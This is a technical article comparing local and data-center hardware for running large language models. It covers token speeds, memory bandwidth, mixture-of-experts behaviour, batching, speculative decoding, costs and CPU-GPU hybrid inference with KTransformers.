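The table compares measured writing speeds with the speed each machine could reach if it had to read the whole model for every token. The first four models are mixtures of experts and the last two are dense.

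| Model | File size | Chip | Measured speed | Limit if every weight were read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | GB10 | 39 tokens/s | 4.2 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.5-122B | about 80 GB | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 21.7 tokens/s | 3.2 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 2 bits | 91 GB | GB10 | 20 tokens/s | 3.0 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-235B | at most 103 GB | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 11 tokens/s | about 2.5 tokens/s |
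| Llama 3.3 70B | about 40 GB | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 5 tokens/s | 6.4 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18 GB | GB10 | 11.0 tokens/s | 15 tokens/s |

The gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek figures are from Ivanov's *Does the code compile?* (2026), which tested the models on short programming tasks. The Qwen3.5-122B figure is from DA-技术分享's *AMD AI MAX+395 跑 QWEN3.5-122B-A10B-MTP-Q4 实测* (2026). The two figures that follow those for DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 on the AMD chip are from Tech Times. The last is from StorageReview, which used 8,192-token prompts.

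Qwen3.5-122B uses 10 billion parameters per token, or about 6.6 GB in this copy. That gives the AMD machine a ceiling of 39 tokens a second, and it reached 56% of that. DeepSeek-R1 on an M3 Ultra reached only 28% of its own ceiling. The AMD machine's slower memory partly explains the difference, because the small delays between operations take up a smaller share of the time when reading the weights takes longer.

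Qwen3.5-122B also has built-in multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, which raised its speed from 21.7 to 33.2 tokens a second. The same feature probably explains some surprisingly high speeds reported for the dense Qwen3.8 27B. Ivanov measured 31 tokens a second on a GB10 box, and AMD advertises up to 24.5 on the Ryzen AI Max+ 395. Reading 18 GB for every token at those speeds would require far more bandwidth than either machine has.

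Larger models can take longer without giving better results. Ivanov ran six programming tasks five times each and checked the results with hidden tests. The dense 27-billion-parameter model passed 28 of 30 attempts and typically took 54 seconds. gpt-oss-120b passed 26 and took 22 seconds. DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to about 2 bits per weight to fit, passed 25 and took 118 seconds, with one attempt lasting 27 minutes. The differences in passes are small enough to be due to chance, but the largest model showed no visible benefit on these tasks.

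### Several users at once

StorageReview's November 2026 tests show what happens when several people share a machine. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collects the results, all for the dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits in llama.cpp:

| Machine | Chip or card | One request | Eight requests, total | Eight requests, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | Intel Arc Pro B70 | 19.8 tokens/s | 35.4 tokens/s | 4.4 tokens/s |
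| ASUS ProArt GR1X | RTX Spark | 13.1 tokens/s | 40.0 tokens/s | 5.0 tokens/s |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | RTX Spark | 13.0 tokens/s | 39.8 tokens/s | 5.0 tokens/s |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64 GB | GB10 | 11.0 tokens/s | 35.3 tokens/s | 4.4 tokens/s |

The $3,999.99 Corsair is faster with one request because it has an ordinary graphics card with 608 GB/s of bandwidth, more than twice that of a GB10. But the card's own memory is far too small for a 120-billion-parameter model. When eight requests share each pass over the weights, bandwidth matters less, and the NVIDIA chips match or outperform the Corsair.

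The comparison isn't exact because the Dell and Corsair ran Linux with 8,192-token prompts, while the RTX Spark machines ran Windows with prompt lengths that StorageReview doesn't give. The price table doesn't list RTX Spark's memory bandwidth, but these results suggest it is at least 236 GB/s. Generating 13.1 tokens a second with an 18 GB model requires that much, unless the software was predicting several tokens at once.

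Mixture-of-experts models gain less from serving several users at once, because different users' tokens often need different experts and the machine has to read them all. ServeTheHome tested such a model, with 35 billion parameters, on the EVO-X5 Pro with up to 32 users. With many users, the machine only matched the older ASRock computer. LMSYS (2025) concluded from an early test that the DGX Spark is suited to experimenting with large models and works best serving smaller models to several users.

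### Why these machines have so much computing power for their bandwidth

Bandwidth is the width of the connection to memory multiplied by how fast each wire carries data. The Ryzen AI Max+ 395 has 256 wires for data, each carrying 8 billion bits a second:

256 × 8 billion ÷ 8 = 256 billion bytes per second

The PRO 495 has the same 256 wires, each carrying 8.533 billion bits a second, for a total of 273 GB/s. Apple's M3 Ultra has slower wires but four times as many, so it reaches 819 GB/s. Adding wires requires a longer chip edge and a more complicated circuit board, which is expensive in a small computer.

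The type of memory also affects speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* compares GB10 with the RTX 5070, a graphics card with 12 GB of memory and 672 GB/s of bandwidth. The card has fewer data wires than GB10, but each one carries more than three times as much data per second. To fit a large model into a small box, NVIDIA gave the DGX Spark slower memory developed for phones and laptops, which packs far more capacity into each chip and needs less power.

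Computing power doesn't face the same limit, because designers can add it inside the chip and double it by halving the precision of the numbers. NVIDIA rates the DGX Spark at a quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, about 3,700 for every byte it can read from memory. Decoding for one user with 4.5-bit weights needs fewer than four operations per byte. Even if the software achieves only a small part of that rate, the processor spends most of its decoding time waiting for data from memory.

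Prefill makes better use of it. When four GB10 machines processed GLM-5.2 prompts at 476 tokens a second, each did about 9.5 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, a single machine would process prompts for Qwen3.5-122B at about 475 tokens a second, taking three and a half minutes for 100,000 tokens. It may be faster because it avoids communication delays between machines, though attention takes more computation as the prompt grows.

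Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* describes a test that replays recorded agent sessions, where most of the work is prompt processing. GB10 is therefore better suited to agents than its text generation speed suggests. The M5 Ultra has much more computing power and bandwidth than GB10 but costs more.

Many of these chips also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a separate part designed to run AI models efficiently. Makers advertise its speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations a second. AMD's PRO 495 has an NPU that reaches up to 55 TOPS, though AMD says this maximum may not be typical. Qwen3.5-122B needs about 20 billion operations per token, so 55 TOPS would be enough for 2,750 tokens a second. But the NPU shares its memory with the rest of the chip, and that memory can supply the weights for only about 41 tokens a second, even if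 the NPU were faster.

Tech Times notes that popular programs such as Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio run language models on the graphics processor, not the NPU. An NPU could in principle speed up prefill or save power, but the advertised number is almost useless for predicting how fast a large model will generate text.

### Does cost follow total or active parameters?

In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (June 2026), Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues argue that when memory bandwidth is the limit, how demanding a model is to run depends on its total parameters, not its active ones. If they are right, large mixture-of-experts models would be poorly suited to small machines.

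One benchmark compared a small mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, with three dense models on a MacBook Pro and a Jetson Orin Nano, an NVIDIA board for robots and similar equipment. The MacBook had an M2 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory, and the Jetson had 8 GB and was set to 15 watts. All models used 4-bit weights and ran in llama.cpp, with answers of up to 256 tokens. Each speed is an average over 45 runs.

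| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Laptop speed | Jetson speed | Jetson energy per token | Jetson peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 127.4 tokens/s | 33.4 tokens/s | 0.45 joules | 1.9 GiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 88.0 tokens/s | 24.6 tokens/s | 0.56 joules | 2.1 GiB |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion | 59.9 tokens/s | 15.4 tokens/s | 0.93 joules | 3.4 GiB |
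| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 114.5 tokens/s | 22.9 tokens/s | 0.96 joules | 8.0 GiB |

OLMoE was 10% slower than Llama on the laptop and 31% slower on the Jetson, where it used 2.1 times as much energy per token. Alfarizy and colleagues found that the router on the Jetson took less than 9% of the time spent in the expert layers, so choosing experts didn't cause the slowdown.

The conclusion is right about memory but too strong about speed. OLMoE has three and a half times as many parameters as Gemma, yet it was faster on both devices. It generated 114.5 tokens a second on the M2 Pro. Reading the whole 4.21 GB file for each token would require 482 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and the laptop has about 200 GB/s, so it must have been reading only part of the model each time.

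OLMoE's energy figure is also puzzling. At the reported average of 8.49 watts and 22.9 tokens a second, it should use 0.37 joules per token, but the reported figure is 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.34 for Llama, fairly close to the reported 0.45. More than half of OLMoE's measured energy therefore seems to have gone to something other than generating tokens. The measurements cover each whole run of the program, so they may include reading the prompt and perhaps some loading, although the study says it excluded loading.

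In the speed table, active parameters predict the larger models' speed much better than total parameters do. gpt-oss-120b generated tokens nine times as fast as a GB10 could if it read every weight for each token, and DeepSeek V4 Flash almost seven times as fast. On the AMD chip, Qwen3-235B was about twice as fast as the dense Llama 3.3 70B, despite having more than three times as many parameters. Energy use probably follows the same pattern. gpt-oss-120b uses less energy per token than the dense 27-billion-parameter model unless it makes a GB10 box draw at least three and a half times as much power.

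Alfarizy and colleagues tested one small mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, on two devices, and they warn against extending their findings to other hardware or to larger designs such as DeepSeek's. On the Jetson, OLMoE slightly exceeded the 8 GB of memory and kept running only because Linux compressed some of the data, which may have slowed the model and raised its energy use. Running it on a Jetson with 16 GB would show how much of the gap came from the shortage of memory.

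## Workstations built from professional and data-center GPUs

A tower with eight of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 graphics cards can hold a trillion-parameter model at about 4 bits per weight entirely in fast memory. The cards alone cost around $70,000. NVIDIA's DGX Station costs about $100,000 and has nearly as much total memory, but two-thirds of it is slow. Neither machine can hold Kimi K3 as released, which needs twice as much memory. Both can produce many times more tokens in total when serving a group at once than when serving one person, which is the main reason data centers can sell tokens cheaply.

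### The two machines

An RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and reads it at 1.8 TB/s, more than six times as fast as DGX Spark. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* (2026) describes a tower with eight of these cards that serves the company's coding agents. Helix gives a price of about $8,500 a card in August 2026, while Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s* gives about $9,500 in June.

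The DGX Station is a tower that MSI, Dell, Supermicro and others build around an NVIDIA circuit board. Its GB300 chip joins a B300, one of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, to a main processor called Grace. Each has its own memory and can read the other's directly. NVIDIA originally planned 288 GB of fast memory but reduced it to 252 GB. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* (2026) infers from this that the company is using partly defective chips, with seven of eight memory stacks working.

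| | Four RTX PRO 6000 | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | DGX Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 384 GB | 768 GB | 252 GB |
| Its bandwidth | 7.2 TB/s combined | 14.4 TB/s combined | 7.1 TB/s |
| Slower shared memory | – | – | 496 GB at 0.396 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 2,400 W for the cards | 4,800 W for the cards | 1,600 W in total |
| Price, mid-2026 | $34,000–38,000 for the cards | $68,000–76,000 for the cards | about $97,000–117,000 |

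In StorageReview's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Review*, the B300 GPU read its own memory at 6.9 TB/s and the Grace CPU's memory at 0.39 TB/s. NVIDIA advertises 0.9 TB/s for the link between the two chips, but Grace's memory can't supply data that fast. The GPU therefore reads model weights stored in Grace's memory about 18 times more slowly than weights stored in its own.

*DGX Station profile* (Turland, 2026) lists offers for the Station from $96,671 at Exxact to $116,500 at Gigabyte. Many sellers only give quotes on request. These prices and the card prices date from June to August, so the memory shortage may have raised them since.

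Power is a problem for both machines in an American office. An ordinary 15-amp, 120-volt circuit supplies 1,800 watts, or 1,440 with the usual safety margin for continuous use. With the same margin, a 20-amp circuit supplies 1,920 watts. The DGX Station therefore needs a 20-amp circuit, and Supermicro specifies a 20-amp outlet for its version.

Helix says its eight-card tower "plugs into a wall outlet", but at 600 watts each the cards would overload any normal American or European socket. The claim is more plausible if the cards have a lower power limit, and Helix says they have blower coolers, which NVIDIA uses on a 300-watt version. Eight of those would still draw 2,400 watts, too much for a 20-amp circuit at 120 volts. At 600 watts per card, the tower would need a heavy-duty 240-volt circuit and would give off as much heat as three electric heaters.

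### Which models fit

The table uses the sizes of roughly 4-bit copies. "Fast" means that all the weights fit in the graphics cards' or B300's own memory.

| Model | Size | Four cards | Eight cards | DGX Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion | 211 GB | fast | fast | fast |
| MiniMax M3 | 233 GB | fast | fast | 21 GB in slow memory |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, 550 billion | 307 GB | fast | fast | 114 GB in slow memory |
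| GLM-5.2, 743 billion | 433 GB | too large | fast | 216 GB in slow memory |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 595 GB | too large | fast | at least 343 GB in slow memory |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | too large | too large | too large |

MiniMax M3 is smaller than the B300's 252 GB of memory, but StorageReview still had to move some experts to the Grace CPU's memory to make room for the KV cache and the software. A tower can also keep some weights in system memory, but the model then runs more slowly.

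The eight-card tower has about 170 GB free after loading Kimi K2.5. *Deploy Kimi-K2.6 on 8× RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (sm_120)* gives instructions for running the similarly sized K2.6 with all its weights on the eight cards. K3 would fit only if heavily compressed. Unsloth's 711 GB version, at about 2 bits per weight, leaves 57 GB free on eight cards and 37 GB on a DGX Station.

### Speeds for one user and for many

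StorageReview tested the DGX Station with prompts and answers of 512 tokens each:

| Model | Weights in slow memory | One user | 32 users, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | none | 149 tokens/s | 1,766 tokens/s |
| MiniMax M3 | 21 GB | 197 tokens/s* | 1,041 tokens/s* |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 114 GB | 43 tokens/s* | 168 tokens/s* |
| GLM-5.2 | 216 GB | 36 tokens/s* | 139 tokens/s* |

The starred results are best cases. They used speculative decoding, and StorageReview set the software to accept every guess, right or wrong, so real speeds would be lower. An NVIDIA representative told Turland that Nemotron-3-Ultra runs at about 35 tokens a second for one user.

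The same representative gave a speed of 40 to 50 tokens a second for Kimi K2.5, which is the closest to a trillion parameters of the models with reported speeds on the Station. That speed is the total for all users, and Turland couldn't learn the prompt length or the number of users. GLM-5.2 reached 60 tokens a second in a demonstration, apparently with a third of its experts removed. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a model reduced this way would take up about 284 GB, so most of it would fit in fast memory.

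Hugging Face's *Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)* reports the best single-user result for the tower on a large model. A 397-billion-parameter model generated 50.5 tokens a second on four cards without speculative decoding, or one token every 20 milliseconds. If it was Qwen3.5-397B, its 17 billion active parameters take up about 9.6 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, which four cards can read in 1.3 milliseconds. Nearly all the remaining time would then have gone to other work, probably small operations and exchanges between cards, so doubling the memory bandwidth would hardly help one user.

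No measured speed seems to be available for a trillion-parameter model on eight of these cards. They should still be far faster than small boxes with slow links, such as the eight linked GB10 machines on which ServeTheHome ran Kimi K2.5 at just over one token a second per user.

### How many GPUs Kimi K3 needs

On K3's Hugging Face page, one user estimated that the model needs 12 H200 or 9 B200 GPUs. The H200 is an older data-center GPU with 141 GB of memory, and the B200 has about 186 GB. K3's 1,561 GB of weights would fill 11.1 H200s or 8.4 B200s, so the estimate is correct for the weights alone.

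Twelve H200s or nine B200s could hold K3's weights, but they would have too little memory left for anything else. A user who ran K3 on 16 H200s reported on Hugging Face that each GPU held 102.75 GB of weights, about 5% more than an even share. With the same overhead, 12 H200s would have about 4 GB free each, and nine B200s about 3 GB each. K3's 96 attention heads also don't divide evenly among nine GPUs, so the B200s would probably have to split the model by layers.

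| GPU | Memory | Needed for the weights alone | Number in SGLang's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| B200 | about 186 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The last column comes from the SGLang developers' guide to running Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The numbers are multiples of eight largely because these GPUs usually come in servers of eight. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) also gives 16 B200s as the minimum and says that K3 "can barely fit" on eight B300s. The weights take up only about two-thirds of their memory, so "barely" makes sense only for a company that needs room for many users' caches.

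Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many users efficiently, but even commercial services can use fewer per copy of a model. CoreWeave, for example, runs each copy of K3 on at least eight GPUs and fits up to nine copies in a 72-GPU rack.

NVIDIA supports linking at most two DGX Stations, which together have 1,496 GB of memory, 65 GB less than K3's released weights require. Sixteen RTX PRO 6000 cards in two towers have a nominal 1,536 GB, which is also slightly too little. If that figure is in binary gigabytes, as is usual for graphics memory, the weights would fit, with about 5 GB free on each card. The cards would cost $136,000 to $152,000.

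### Batching

Batching lets several users share each reading of the weights. Suppose a dense model takes up 100 GB and a machine reads memory at 1 TB/s. Each pass takes a tenth of a second, so one user gets 10 tokens a second. Eight users in a batch also get 10 each, for a total of 80. This works until the arithmetic, or reading each user's own KV cache, takes longer than reading the weights.

A mixture-of-experts model gains less at first. If K3's router spreads its 16 choices per token evenly over the 896 experts in each layer, the number of different experts that *n* tokens need is, on average:

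experts read per layer = 896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ)

Two tokens need almost 32, but as the batch grows, new tokens increasingly choose experts that the GPU has already read for someone else. The table adds the 111 GB of weights that every token uses:

| Users | Experts read per layer | Data read per pass | Data read per token | Highest gain in total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB | – |
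| 8 | 120 | 305 GB | 38 GB | 3.6 times |
| 64 | 613 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB | 8 times |
| 512 | 896 | 1,556 GB | 3 GB | 45 times |

A dense model's total speed could rise eightfold with 8 users and 64-fold with 64. For K3, going from 8 to 64 users only slightly more than doubles the total speed, and each person's text appears less than a third as fast. An office team would fall in this unfavorable range. Past a few hundred users, each pass reads nearly every expert, so adding users increases the amount of data read by almost nothing.

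StorageReview's results on the DGX Station show a similar difference between small models. With 128 users, the total speed of Mistral Small 24B, a dense model, was 66 times its single-user speed, while that of gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, was 42 times its single-user speed.

K3's throughput on the 16 H200s rose 2.6-fold, from 16.8 tokens a second with one user to 43.9 with eight, and 8.7-fold with 54 users. These gains are close to what the formula gives, but that may be a coincidence because the GPUs were using only a small part of their bandwidth. The person who ran the test blamed the slow single-user speed on converting 4-bit weights to a format the H200 can use.

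Slow memory makes batching much less useful. With 32 users, GLM-5.2 uses nearly all its experts on every pass, including the 216 GB in Grace's memory. Reading that 216 GB at 0.39 TB/s takes 0.55 seconds. If each user gets three tokens per pass, as in StorageReview's best case, the limit for all 32 users combined is 173 tokens a second. The measured total was 139, or about four tokens a second per user. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was entirely in fast memory, generated 55 tokens a second for each of 32 users.

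### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets its extra tokens from a draft model's guesses instead of from other users. If the draft model proposes seven tokens, the large model calculates its own probabilities for those seven positions and the next one in a single pass.

The software checks the guesses from left to right. If the draft model gave a guess a probability of 50% and the large model gives it 40%, the software keeps the guess with a probability of 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. It always keeps a guess if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did. This rule makes every token exactly as likely as it would have been without the draft model. If all seven guesses pass, the large model's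 last calculation supplies an eighth token.

If each guess has an 80% chance of passing, the average number of tokens per pass is:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁷ ≈ 4.2

At 60%, the average is only 2.5, so predictable text speeds up most. With seven guesses per pass, vLLM measured 4.73 accepted tokens per pass on coding and similar tasks and 2.61 on creative writing. On 16 GB300 GPUs, the method raised K3's single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

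On a machine limited by bandwidth, reading the extra experts would reduce the gain. K3's speed would only double at 4.73 tokens per pass, and would rise by less than 20% at 2.61. The gain may be somewhat larger in practice, since neighboring tokens probably share more experts than unrelated ones.

Speculative decoding helps less when a machine is busy, as Helix's tower shows. After Helix switched to vLLM with a better draft model, the tower's speed running DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 8 bits rose from 39 to 204 tokens a second for a single request. Helix credits speculative decoding with this fivefold gain, but faster software must account for part of it, because each pass produced only about 3.3 tokens and the earlier setup had also used some guessing. The highest total across many requests rose much less, from 653 to 947 tokens a second. Processing many requests in a pass leaves less idle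 computing power for checking guesses. Helix doesn't give its prompt lengths.

### Why tokens cost less in a data center

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* measures the throughput of one B300 in a server, using 4-bit weights, 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The totals and costs include both prompt and answer tokens.

| Speed for each user | Total per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
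|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens/s | 5,068 tokens/s | $0.12 |
| 50 tokens/s | 3,504 tokens/s | $0.18 |
| 100 tokens/s | 1,702 tokens/s | $0.37 |
| 150 tokens/s | 435 tokens/s | $1.44 |

Faster service costs more because it requires smaller batches. At 50 tokens a second per user, one GPU generates about 390 output tokens a second, enough for nearly eight users, while also processing their prompts.

The DGX Station's GPU is almost the same as the data center's B300 and costs about as much per hour. A $100,000 Station that runs continuously for four years costs $2.85 an hour before electricity, while SemiAnalysis uses rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for a B300. But the Station generates only 40 to 50 tokens a second with Kimi K2.5, which is about the same size as K2.6. That is about $18 per million answer tokens, compared with $1.60 in the data center at the lowest rental price.

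The data center does better because several GPUs together hold the entire model in fast memory and dozens of users share each pass. It can also keep its GPUs busy day and night. If the Station's owner uses it for only two hours a day, each token costs twelve times as much as it would if the machine ran constantly, or roughly a hundred times the data center's cost. These ratios are rough because the conditions of the K2.5 figure are unknown, but better software is unlikely to close a gap that large.

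Buying access to K3 is also cheap compared with buying the hardware. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so the $150,000 that 16 RTX PRO 6000 cards might cost would pay for 10 billion tokens, ignoring charges for prompts. A machine generating 100 tokens a second continuously would need more than three years to produce that many.

### How many people or agents can share one

NVIDIA's deployment guide *Kimi K2.6* targets 50 tokens a second per user. At that speed, Helix's tower could serve about 19 people or agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A DGX Station running the 125 GB MiniMax M2.7 can serve more users at lower speeds. StorageReview measured about 37 tokens a second for each of 128 users with short prompts, and 27 for each of 64 users with 8,192-token prompts. With Kimi K2.5, the Station can serve only one person at 50 tokens a second, or four or five at about 10.

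These figures understate how many agents can share a machine, because agents aren't always writing. NVIDIA's example of an agent request has 64,000 tokens of input, 90% of them already in the cache, and an answer of 400 tokens. Writing the answer takes eight seconds at the target speed, and the agent may then run a test or another program for a while. If agents spent half their time running programs, nearly 40 could share Helix's tower. But the machine must also read 6,400 new tokens for each request, which takes computing time away from writing, so the real number is probably lower.

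For large models, dividing the Station's GPU among users is a poor alternative to batching. NVIDIA lets the owner split the GPU into up to seven parts, but each of seven parts would have only 36 GB of fast memory and would need its own copy of the weights. With batching, users share one copy, which leaves room for a much larger model.

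## Trillion-parameter models on a server processor and one graphics card

A server with one processor, 768 GB of ordinary memory and one graphics card runs Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, at about 20 tokens a second with a little over 4 bits per weight. In June 2026, a research team reached similar speeds with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 at their original 8 bits per weight, using two server processors and two consumer graphics cards. Both machines keep the models' experts in main memory and compute them on the server processors. This method became popular in early 2025, when server memory was cheap. By February 2026, the memory for the smaller machine cost more than $26,000 on the open market.

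### How the machine divides the work

The graphics card computes attention and holds the KV cache and the weights that every token uses. Main memory holds the routed experts. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts 17 billion of DeepSeek V3's parameters on the card and the other 654 billion in main memory. At 4.5 bits per weight, the 17 billion parameters take up less than 10 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card.

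Attention in DeepSeek's models takes a lot of arithmetic, so it suits the graphics card. The experts take so little arithmetic for a single user that a server processor can compute them about as fast as it can read their weights from memory.

V3 has 58 layers with experts. In each one, the card computes attention and then runs the router, which picks 8 of the 256 experts. The card sends the processor the IDs of those experts and the token's current state, a list of 7,168 numbers. The processor's cores read the eight experts' weights from main memory and multiply the list by them, while the card computes the shared expert. The processor then combines the eight results into another list of 7,168 numbers and sends it back. The card adds this list to the shared expert's output and starts the next layer.

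The card could instead fetch the eight experts and compute them itself, but the link would make this much slower. Eight experts have about 352 million weights, or 198 MB at 4.5 bits each. The link in Chen and colleagues' machine carries at most 32 GB/s, so moving them would take about 6 milliseconds per layer and 360 milliseconds per token, limiting the machine to fewer than three tokens a second. The two lists of numbers come to about 29 KB at 16 bits each, one seven-thousandth as much data, and cross the link in about a microsecond. The processors can read the experts in place at up to 440 GB/s, which takes 0.45 milliseconds per layer.

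Moving the weights to the graphics card makes sense for a long prompt, because hundreds or thousands of tokens share each transfer. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) applies this by streaming each layer's experts to the card to process the prompt, then leaving them in main memory and computing on the processor to generate the answer.

### The ceiling of a DDR5 server

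Server memory connects to the processor through several channels, each of which moves 8 bytes at a time. A current AMD server processor has 12 channels for DDR5, the current type of main memory. With modules that make 6.4 billion transfers a second, the bandwidth is:

12 × 6.4 billion × 8 = 614 billion bytes per second

A model with 32 billion active parameters at 4 bits each reads 16 GB of weights from memory per token. If the processor does all the computation, its memory bandwidth of 614 GB/s allows at most 38 tokens a second (614 ÷ 16).

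Adding a graphics card raises the limit on generation speed. In Kimi K2.5, about 21 billion of the 32 billion active parameters are in routed experts. Reading those from main memory takes 17 milliseconds per token, and a card with 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth reads the rest in 3 milliseconds. The total of 20 milliseconds allows about 49 tokens a second.

The owner of such a server, with a 16-core AMD EPYC 9175F, twelve 64 GB memory modules and a 96 GB RTX PRO 6000, measured its speed with and without the graphics card. *Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference* (2026) reports that it generated up to 12.9 tokens a second without the card, running K2.5 at about 4.3 bits. With the card, it reached 19.6 tokens a second with 6,000 to 9,000 tokens of context, according to *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* (2026). This higher speed is 40% of the ceiling and about the same as that of the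 pair of 512 GB Mac Studios that ran Kimi K2.7 Code.

The graphics card matters much more when the text is long. Without it, a slightly larger copy of K2.5 took 44 minutes to read a 16,148-token prompt and then wrote 2.4 tokens a second. With it, the server read 5,330 tokens in 41 seconds and still wrote 19.6 tokens a second. The owner also reports 9.3 tokens a second "at 128K context" without the card, but 128K seems to be the maximum length in the settings, and the test probably used far less text.

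### KTransformers

The project that popularized this method is KTransformers, free software from Tsinghua University and a company called Approaching.AI. In February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, KTransformers' *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* (2025) showed R1 and V3 running with 382 GB of main memory and 14 GB on the card. "Desktop" was generous, since the test machine was a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 1 TB of memory. The speeds are for a 500-token prompt and the Q4_K_M version:

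| Software | Processors | Reading speed | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 2 | 10.3 tokens/s | 4.5 tokens/s |
| KTransformers | 1 | 54.2 tokens/s | 8.7 tokens/s |
| KTransformers | 2 | 82.9 tokens/s | 12.2 tokens/s |

Later versions process prompts faster by using AMX, a set of matrix instructions in recent Xeons. A preview that month processed a 2,000-token prompt at 255 tokens a second.

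Chen and colleagues attribute the rest of the time to the start commands that the processor must send for every small operation on the card. llama.cpp sent about 3,000 of these per token at 5 microseconds each, or 15 milliseconds in total. Fiddler, an older research program, sent more than 7,000 at 16 microseconds each. KTransformers records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command, which made text generation up to 23% faster.

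The other problem is that the processor and the card wait for each other. The card can't start on the next layer's attention until the processor finishes the experts, and the processor then waits for the card to send the next list. KTransformers can reduce this waiting by delaying some experts. The processor finishes the two highest-scoring experts first, the card moves on, and the results of the other six are added one layer later. This raised writing speed by up to 45%, but the model no longer computes exactly what its developer trained it to compute. On LiveBench, a broad set of test questions, delaying six of eight experts lowered V3's average score by 0.5%, while skipping those six lowered it by 13.3%.

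More graphics cards help a single user little, because most of the experts stay in main memory. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) tested V3 at 4 bits with 128-token prompts. With one request, eight cards were 26% faster than one. With eight requests at once, they reached 3.6 times the total speed of one card, or nearly 20 tokens a second per request, because the extra cards could hold some of the most used experts.

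### Why a second processor adds less than double

Each processor in a two-processor server has its own memory and reaches the other's over a link. On Chen and colleagues' machine, a processor read its own memory at 220 GB/s and the other's at 125 GB/s. Software that ignores this difference wastes most of the second processor's capacity. With Fiddler, for example, one layer of V3 took 6.9 milliseconds on one processor and 5.8 on two.

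KTransformers first solved this by giving each processor its own copy of the experts, which roughly doubles the memory needed. It later split each expert between the two processors, so each reads only its own half and the two then add their partial results. This was up to 63% faster than treating the memory as one pool.

A second processor wouldn't double the speed even if the two split their work perfectly, because it doesn't make the graphics card faster. Chen and colleagues found that their two processors were busy 74% of the time when running V3 at 16 bits without delayed experts. With one processor, the processors' share of the work would take twice as long, and each token would take 1.74 times as long. The second processor could therefore increase the speed by at most 74%, and in the February 2025 release it increased it by 40%.

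### The June 2026 system

In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the chip company Xingyun Integrated Circuits, set out to match a cloud service on a machine of this kind. Their targets, both taken from cloud services, were at least 20 tokens a second for a single user and a wait of no more than 30 seconds for the first word. They also wanted to run the models at their original 8-bit precision, without delaying or skipping experts.

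Their machine has two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, which they describe as low-end for servers. Its 24 modules of 48 GB hold 1.15 TB and have a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB/s. It also has two RTX 5090 graphics cards with 32 GB each. The table gives writing speeds for one user:

| Model | Bits per weight | Software | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | Wang and colleagues | 21.5 tokens/s | about 20 at 32,000 tokens |
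| Kimi K2 | 8 | Wang and colleagues | 22.4 tokens/s | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8 | Wang and colleagues | 28 tokens/s | 19 at 128,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8 | KTransformers | 22 tokens/s | about 15 at 128,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8 | ik_llama.cpp | 14 tokens/s | – |

The last program is a volunteer's faster variant of llama.cpp. All five results come from the same machine, so the comparison of writing speeds is fair.

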